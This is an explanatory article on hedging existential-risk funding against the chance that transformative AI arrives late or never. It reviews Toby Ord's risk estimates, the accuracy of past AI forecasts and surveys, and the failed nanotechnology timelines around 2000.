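# Hedging existential-risk portfolios against long or mistaken AI timelines

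## What the hedge is and what it answers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, charities, officials and a few large donors work to reduce these risks. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Many people in the field now expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and some conclude that work on the other risks has lost most of its value. Hedging responds to that conclusion by putting part of the money and effort into work that would do the most good if such AI comes late or never, since the expected date may be wrong.

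### How large the risks are

A common starting point is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the chance that each source of risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The total was about one in six, or 17%, and AI accounted for roughly ten of those percentage points. Ord meant the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, any of which could easily be three times too high or too low. The essay *Critical review of The Precipice* mainly criticizes the one-in-six total.

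In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the estimates had moved far. He gave directions of change but no new numbers.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Change by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

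Climate risk fell partly because emissions were heading between the two lowest of the four standard scenarios, and partly because scientists had ruled out some of the worst possibilities for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. Nuclear risk rose because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States, and a collapse in funding for arms reduction work. The news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but health agencies performed worse than Ord had expected and governments spent little on preparing for the next outbreak. Ord also saw mixed developments in AI, where the race between companies had worsened but government interest had suddenly grown.

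These estimates cover a century, and the AI figure does not depend on AI arriving this decade, but the arrival date matters for the other rows. If a pandemic risk of 1 in 30 is spread evenly over the hundred years, it comes to about 1 in 600 for the next five years and 1 in 60 for the next fifty. If advanced AI will either end the danger from pandemics or end everything, someone who expects it in five years has a tenth as much pandemic risk left to work on as someone who expects it in fifty. The even spread is a simplification, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build in the meantime, but this arithmetic is most of the reason short timelines favor work on AI.

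### Timelines, portfolios and hedges

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay the research organisation Forethought published in 2026, Ord's markers include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chose this threshold because transformative AI is likely to disrupt plans that produce results only after it arrives, whereas plans that produce results earlier can go more or less as intended.

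An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People often compress it into one year, and a good deal goes missing when they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting powerful AI early, has a distribution that peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential terms. It puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. A planner who prepared only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three, on the numbers of a man whom most people count as a believer in short timelines. (Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038.)

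An early world is a possible future in which transformative AI arrives within about five years, and a late world is one in which it arrives much later or never. People have to spend money and choose careers before anyone knows which world they are in.

A portfolio is how a funder or a community divides its money and people among risks. A hedge is the part of the portfolio that does the most good if the leading forecast is wrong. Hedging applies far more to the portfolio than to the individual. Ord told Robert Wiblin in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that somebody should be working on each plausible timeframe, but no individual needs to cover them all. A biologist with twenty years in vaccine research and a programmer who can start on AI safety tomorrow might both be in the right place.

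The direction of a hedge depends on the leading forecast. Ord usually speaks of hedging against AI arriving *early*, when the world is least prepared, and he thinks most governments do far too little of it. Among people who already work on existential risk, the leading forecast is early, so for them a hedge means preparing for AI to arrive late. In January 2026, in Toby Tremlett's thread *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Ord described the effective altruism community's attention to short timelines as "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". He argued that even if the community has the median date right, it does too little for the half of cases that fall after it.

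### Three arguments for dropping everything else

The Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to choose between causes, describes three versions of the argument that a coming AI revolution makes other work useless or nearly so. The team is sceptical of all three.

The optimistic version is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, will be capable enough to solve the other problems, so human work on them now only duplicates what machines will soon do better. This argument depends on AI coming soon. The team remarks that even if AI fixes everything in five years, five years of gains are worth having, and the gains grow with a longer wait. Timing matters more for existential risks than for most causes, since an aligned AI cannot rescue a civilisation that a pandemic destroyed ten years before anyone built it.

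In the pessimistic version, misaligned AI kills everyone or leaves people in some permanent and terrible condition, which makes the other problems moot. A person saved by a vaccine this year dies anyway, so the vaccine's value depends on how long that person lives before the catastrophe. The vaccine adds three years of life if the catastrophe is three years away, but most of an adult life if it is forty years away. In the longer case, a world that avoided a pandemic also has forty years to make AI safe.

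The remaining version holds that, whether AI turns out good or bad, it will change what things cost, which problems are pressing and what is politically possible. Today's plans will therefore be obsolete, and the sensible course is to save money, keep options open and wait until the changes have settled. Little is lost by waiting if the wait is short. The team gives the example of research on healthcare infrastructure in a poor country. The research is probably useless if AI transforms the country next year, but it may do a great deal of good first if that change is twenty years away.

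So all three depend heavily on when AI arrives, and a hedge addresses that dependence. The team also has replies that would hold even if AI were certain to arrive soon. These are worth summarizing briefly because they show what the case for the hedge does not need to prove.

It answers the optimists by pointing out that problems often persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Excellent treatments for HIV exist, but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. AI will also help both sides of some contests. Factory farming companies will certainly use AI to defend their industry, whereas no industry profits from malaria. If "AI will solve it" is a reason to stop work on pandemics, it looks like a reason to stop work on AI safety too.

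The team responds to the pessimists that a full nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet nobody takes this as a reason to work only on nuclear war. The case for other work depends on how probable the catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, work on other problems is still worthwhile in the other 90% of cases. This reply weakens as the probability rises, and it offers little reassurance to somebody who puts the chance of doom at 90%.

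There is always a case for waiting to learn more before acting, and AI only makes it stronger. But a field that stops work while it waits loses its people. Some work on other risks also helps the AI transition. Pathogen surveillance and habits of international cooperation, for example, could be useful in an AI crisis as well as in an epidemic.

### Undercut or outweighed

The most probing objection to the team's post came from a commenter, who agreed that much other work is about as valuable as it ever was but thought this hardly mattered. In the commenter's view, the main argument for putting AI first is that AI is so important that work on it does more good, and was never that other work is useless.

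AI *undercuts* a project if AI's arrival removes the project's value. It *outweighs* a project if the project keeps its value but the same money or time would achieve more if spent on AI. The team studied only undercutting. It replied that it doubted other projects are always outweighed, but conceded that if they were, the question it had studied would not be important.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic well-known writers on AI, argue that the danger from superintelligence outweighs other dangers. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* treats nuclear war and bioterrorism as real threats but superintelligence as uniquely pressing. They write, "We aren't saying that other issues should be ignored". One reason they give for the priority is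 that investors are putting tens of billions of dollars into more capable AI, while nobody is investing on that scale in "superviruses".

An invented example shows why the difference matters for a hedge. Suppose a grant for pandemic prevention does 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, because AI would then undercut the grant's work. A funder who sees a 40% chance of late arrival should value the grant at 4 units. The grant would be worthless only to a funder who was certain that AI would arrive early.

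Now suppose the same money, spent on AI safety, achieves 100 units in an early world and 30 in a late one, and that AI safety is the better option in both. Being wrong about the date then doesn't change the ranking. A hedge against wrong dates therefore answers the undercutting claim directly but the outweighing claim only in part. It answers more of the outweighing claim if late worlds lower the value of present AI work, or raise the value of other work, enough to reverse the ranking there. It also does so if each further AI grant achieves less than the one before, until the best remaining pandemic grant beats the best remaining AI grant.

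Ord's figures suggest that the outweighing claim is serious. Without assuming that AI comes soon, he rates the risk from AI over a century at three times that from engineered pandemics and a hundred times that from nuclear war. But the value of the next dollar spent against a risk depends on the risk's size, how far money can reduce it, and how much others already spend, so a smaller risk that everyone has abandoned may be a better use of the money.

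Another commenter took a position in between, suggesting that AI might cut the expected value of other causes by 50 to 90%, which would still justify moving a lot of money. The team accepted that such cuts apply to many projects, but it would not adopt any flat discount, because AI can also make a project more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons add only a little at present, because lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers. If AI supplies that knowledge, the controls may be the main obstacle left.

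The way funders categorise grants can hide cases like this one. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025), from the same organisation, noted in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that AI does not fit comfortably under the traditional headings of global health, animal welfare and existential risk. If a funder files AI under existential risk and keeps that heading's total fixed, every dollar added for AI is taken from work on pandemics or nuclear war, whether or not anyone has compared the projects.

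### Three ways for the forecast to be wrong

"Timelines may be wrong" can mean several things, and they call for different preparations.

The simplest possibility is that transformative AI comes later than people expect. Research may run into obstacles, or the systems may arrive on time but take years to have their effect. Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and guessed that the gap between raw intelligence and senior-level competence could last from six months to twenty years, depending on the work. If transformative AI comes late, AI safety remains important and slow projects have time to produce results, but pandemics and nuclear weapons also have more time to cause harm.

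AI may also never become transformative. Progress could level off because of rising complexity or some fundamental limit, which Ord still thought possible in July 2026. Or AI could do everything its builders promised and the world could absorb it. The Rethink Priorities team recalls that Bertrand Russell, writing in 1951, expected the century to end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government, barring something quite unforeseeable. Countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but none of the three happened. If forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong in the same way, preparations for an AI takeover will have achieved little, and older risks will make up a larger share of the century's total risk.

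Society may also stop advanced AI from being built. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until there was a compelling case for lifting it, and he believes the United States and China could eventually agree on one. Mass unemployment might also make slowing AI a way to win elections. Such a ban would delay superintelligence only while it held. Ord warns that it could leave many developers just below the permitted limit, ready to race once it lifts. AI work would therefore continue during the ban, much of it on verification and maintaining the agreement.

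A funder can accept that the date of transformative AI is uncertain and still give nearly everything to work on AI risk. Scenarios where AI arrives early might be improbable and still deserve most of the money, because they would catch people unprepared and because work done just before AI arrives may count for more. The funder still has to decide how large the hedge should be and what it should contain.

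## How accurate AI forecasts have been

The size of a hedge depends partly on how reliable AI forecasts are, and they have erred in both directions. Scientists and writers have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates were too early. Many people conclude that AI has always been twenty years away and that today's short forecasts are probably too short as well. In the past few years, though, forecasts of what AI can do have more often underestimated progress.

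### The predictions behind AI's reputation

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where a predictor had given a range. The years varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years were common. The closest they came to a pattern was a cluster 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had also clustered about 15 to 25 years ahead.

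Predictors may choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant, but far enough off that nobody can check the prediction until their careers are nearly over. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the rival explanation that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no sign of predicting AI better than anyone else, and that everyone should be much less certain about dates. They had theoretical reasons to expect experts to do no better. People develop good judgment where they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters of the first human-level AI get almost no such feedback.

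Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. She had noticed that the published data contained no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that showed how each predictor arrived at a date. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries in that column, and exactly 62 predictions had it. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

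Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups. The data were thin, but the groups now differed. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. These figures don't show which group was the most accurate, and people who already expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated the effect of this self-selection on the median prediction at around two decades. It added somewhat less than a decade for people's tendency to publish the more exciting dates.

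Counting failed forecasts can also mislead. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proven wrong only when its date passes, so all fifteen failures were bound to be too early. A forecast of 2100 that should have been 2030 would not yet be counted among them.

AI hype has also been less consistent than its reputation suggests. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the original sources and placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of it was as extreme as people remember. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

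Other famous examples of overoptimism are weaker. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any man's work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years off, and the article contained at least one factual error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% wrongly expected adult human-level AI within twenty years, but 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

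After 1973 most researchers became cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser knew of only three published dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people questioned by one interviewer. The saying that human-level AI is "always twenty years away" describes these groups better than the field as a whole.

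### What researchers answer when asked

Surveys are less prone to self-selection than collections of published predictions because they start with a list of people to ask. In 2016 Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) uses a demanding definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which should have produced nearly the same answer.

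| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast date by 77 years in the 2016 survey, far more than the date moved between surveys. Scott Alexander suggests in his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, had no settled view, and made up an answer on the spot.

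A separate team ran a survey in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports its median as 2060. The few respondents who had also answered in 2016 had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. So the overall median barely moved for six years while AI improved a great deal. After ChatGPT came out, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a median thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

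Grace's surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, where forecasts can be checked. Alexander scored them in mid-2023, and the 2016 panel's forecasts looked excellent. Six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later. The panel had correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would be able to write high-school history essays. The only result outside its 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

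The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did far worse. Nine milestones arrived before its median dates, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the panel answered, including an AI's 2019 victory over champion poker players, which the panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the panel had placed between four and ten years away.

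Alexander's count can mislead in the opposite direction from the older data. The panel's earliest median was 2024, so none of its milestones could have been late by mid-2023. But if the panel had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived in the earliest tenth of their range, and eight did so within a year.

Alexander's explanation is that people use dates to express how hard something feels. They say a task that seems difficult but possible is "six years away", whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between what a fixed date and a fixed number of years away would give. Forecasts made this way could be too early when progress is slow, as in the 1960s, and too late when it is fast.

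### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts on thousands of questions. It gives more weight to forecasters with good records. According to Alexander, the forecast for the easier of its two main questions about general AI began at 2055, then dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It climbed most of the way back for no obvious reason. In April 2022 it fell sharply again when Google published a paper on its PaLM model, which mostly confirmed that larger training runs kept producing better models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved it. This path starts closer and is less steady than the one people often describe, in which the forecast fell from about fifty years away to about five within five years.

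If the 2023 forecast was about right, the one from three years earlier was some 25 years too late. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a round trip of fifteen or twenty years suggests that much of the change reflected the forecasters' mood. Forecasts from explicit models have moved too. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated that computers powerful enough to train a brain-sized AI would become affordable in 2052. Two years later, Cotra's median was 2040.

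Metaculus does better on questions that resolve soon. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared its record on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple rule based on how often such events had happened before. Metaculus beat the rule comfortably, but by less on the 56 questions about AI.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were specialists in those threats and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that level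 by then. Across that question and three about standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

The participants were too optimistic about carbon removal, expecting machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with views about long-term risk, so the tournament's results are little help in deciding whose AI timeline to believe.

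A survey by the publication AI Digest was answered by 421 people with much shorter timelines. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared their forecasts with the actual state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
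| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters expected rapid progress and were mostly right. They overestimated how quickly AI would improve at software repair and how quickly public concern would grow, but even they underestimated revenue by almost half. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

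The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

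The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its median dates for AI that matches top human experts about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had improved faster over the winter than the group expected. Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Revenue has exceeded the scenario's figure for 2026, which was $55 billion a year for the leading company. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year.

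Specialists outside this circle have made less accurate forecasts this year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

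The same panel had considered the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September the panel's median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many sceptics argued that AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for such problems. Several pointed out that models solved fewer than a tenth of the questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

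A year later OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. "We're a little bit in shock", Diego Córdoba, one of the two mathematicians who had developed the approach the AI used, told Scientific American. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had gone by then too. A model scored 97.6% on it in September, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

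Part of the panel's caution came from the Clay Institute's rule that it waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who gave the 2027 question only 2%, explained this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The low forecasts for 2027 may therefore still prove correct under the question's wording. The arguments about creativity have held up less well. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, double the panel's median, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Other forecasters dismissed that statement as corporate talk, but a different company produced a solution twenty months after he made it.

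The surveys of AI researchers missed by more. As Alexander words the milestone, the 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why such dates are hard to guess. They wrote that forecasters can estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but can't tell when a problem that needs a new idea is about to be solved. They took the age of the hypothesis as a hint that it would not be solved soon, but it was solved fourteen years later.

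### Whether the record supports later dates

A poor forecasting record is a reason to spread AI timelines over a wider range of dates, but to shift them later only if the mistaken forecasts mostly predicted dates that were too early.

The width of a forecast's range matters a good deal for a hedge, though, even if the median stays the same. If a forecaster's median wait for transformative AI is four years, with an 80% range of two to eight, a standard skewed curve (a lognormal) gives about a 5% chance of waiting more than ten years. Widening the range to between one and sixteen years, with the same median, raises that chance to about 20%. It also raises the chance that AI arrives within a year from under 1% to 10%, so greater uncertainty calls for more preparation for a very early arrival as well.

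The case for moving the whole distribution later is strongest for the dates that AI's founders and early enthusiasts gave between 1956 and 1973. Those dates were too early, often by decades. The next twenty years provide little evidence because hardly anyone published a date. For later predictions of human-level AI, it is fair to add some years to volunteered dates because the people who volunteer them tend to be optimists, but this reason is weaker for survey answers.

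Recent forecasts of specific AI abilities have tended to underestimate progress. The 2022 researcher survey, the superforecasters and the expert panel on mathematics all expected progress later than it came, and most of the short-timeline forecasters' benchmark guesses for 2025 were close or too low. The exceptions mostly concerned society's response, such as public concern and company valuations, along with one coding test. Longer lists of predictions have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018.

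Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, and AI's success on tests does not settle the date. Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a code base of millions of lines. Someone can accept that AI will pass every exam early and still expect the economy to change slowly. AI revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which is some evidence against slow change, but large software sales are still far from a doubling in the pace of technological progress.

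A late-world hedge insures against short-timeline forecasts being wrong, so their accuracy matters most here. The grading of *AI 2027* is the clearest evidence that these forecasts predict progress too early, but it suggests only a small correction. At 65% of the expected pace, a development forecast to take two years takes about three. The extra year would not be enough for a vaccine programme that needs fifteen. Alexander warned that people on both sides treat general uncertainty as uncertainty only in the direction they prefer. A hedger needs more than the recent record of AI forecasting to get from "forecasts are unreliable" to "AI will probably be late", perhaps a case such as molecular nanotechnology, where many of the same people expected a transformation that did not come.

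## Nanotechnology as an earlier mistaken timeline

Around 2000, several people who later shaped the study of AI risk thought that molecular nanotechnology might arrive before advanced AI and kill everyone. This technology would build objects atom by atom, using machines smaller than a living cell. They published dates for its arrival, founded organisations and set priorities around those dates. Most of the dates have passed without the technology being developed.

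### Machines that build with atoms

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny machines could build things by moving individual atoms. The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a way to do this in a 1981 paper and presented it to the public in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to a history by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded that year, engineers would start by redesigning proteins to hold reactive pieces of molecules in precise positions. Those first machines would help build better ones, leading after several generations to "assemblers" that could make almost any arrangement of atoms that the laws of nature allow.

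Living cells show that part of this is possible. A ribosome is a molecular machine that joins small molecules into proteins with atomic precision. Drexler expected artificial machines to do similar work with much stronger materials. An assembler could also copy itself. If each copy took a day to make, one assembler would become more than a billion in thirty days. Goods would then cost little more than their raw materials, and tiny medical robots could repair damaged cells.

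The machines' ability to copy themselves also made the idea frightening. Machines that could feed on the natural environment might turn it into more machines, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". *Engines of Creation* warns that artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). The other danger was deliberate misuse, since anyone who controlled such a factory could make new weapons quickly, cheaply and in huge numbers.

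Drexler later called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, though he still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. By then he was proposing a factory the size of a microwave oven instead of swarms of assemblers. In a 2004 paper, which the institute announced in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, he and Chris Phoenix explained that manufacturing did not need free-roaming machines that copied themselves.

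Drexler doubted that bans would work, because they would drive development abroad or underground. He preferred sealed laboratories, factories that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium. The Foresight Institute held research conferences from 1989 and helped write safety guidelines between 2000 and 2006. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concentrated on the consequences. In February 2005 it briefed a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences with an early version of Phoenix's *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*.

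### A deadline for superintelligence

In a 1999 essay, written when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Ben Garfinkel quoted the essay in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), and other texts from the time confirm that the forecast was serious. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and new investment. If nobody intervened, he expected a future that "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

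This forecast set his timetable for AI. He thought that at the current pace, self-improving AI would arrive in 2020, about ten years after nanotechnology. He considered speeding up AI the only practical remedy, so he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He said these were deadlines, not the most likely dates. He planned a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which he thought would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The institute opened in July 2000 with the aim of building a superintelligence quickly. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk.

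The deadline also changed how much danger Yudkowsky would accept. In the email thread *The next 100 months* (October 1999), he endorsed a correspondent's summary in which nanotechnological war was "virtually certain". The correspondent also doubted that people would survive a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know whether they would, and put the probability between 10% and 60%. Accepting those odds looks reasonable only to someone who expects near-certain destruction otherwise.

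In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival, with a nanotechnological war most likely before 2015. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), den Otter objected that Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology and underrated superintelligence, and described a contest between the two as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". Yudkowsky now also considers superintelligence the greater danger.

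In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom also ranked nanotechnology above AI. He published a list of ways humanity might suddenly end, ordered roughly by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and grey goo came sixth. Bostrom also thought early superintelligence was desirable, partly because it would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and defences against them. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reprints the passage.

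Nanotechnology still ranked alongside AI as an extinction risk in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference for their Global Catastrophic Risks Survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that nanotechnological weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. Engineered pandemics got 2%, nuclear war 1% and a nanotechnology accident 0.5%. The poll was informal and the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so the results are evidence of what worried this community but only weak evidence of the real risk.

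### What failed to happen

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) also gave dates. In an April 2005 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), CRN staff declined to say when human-level AI would arrive because they were not experts on it. They said they were experts on nanotechnology and felt safe predicting molecular manufacturing within ten years. By 2008, according to IEET's *CRN at Five Years Old*, they had pushed their expected date back by about five years, but still thought the technology would almost certainly exist by 2020 to 2025. They were encouraged that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and took the convergence to mean that uncertainty was shrinking.

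The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced laboratory attempts to build diamondoid nanomachines. The most direct was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Their first task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

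Because a tool can't grip and release atoms, it has to bond to a pair of them, press them down until they also bond to the surface, and then pull away. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall, and ripping your hand away. The atoms may come away with the tool. In one early simulation, a tool tipped with germanium left them behind only one time in five, and a tool tipped with silicon never did. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

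Only one team tried any of this in practice. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticized the proposals before joining the project. Starting in 2008, his group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few images of its surface, which were too blurred to show whether an atom had landed where it should. The group switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of a microscope. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond. It had much less money than it wanted, which weakens its failure as evidence that the task is impossible.

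In June 2015 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a review of the technology's risks, now online as *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. It reports little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field would be extremely unlikely to miss a sudden advance, unless it came from a secret government project.

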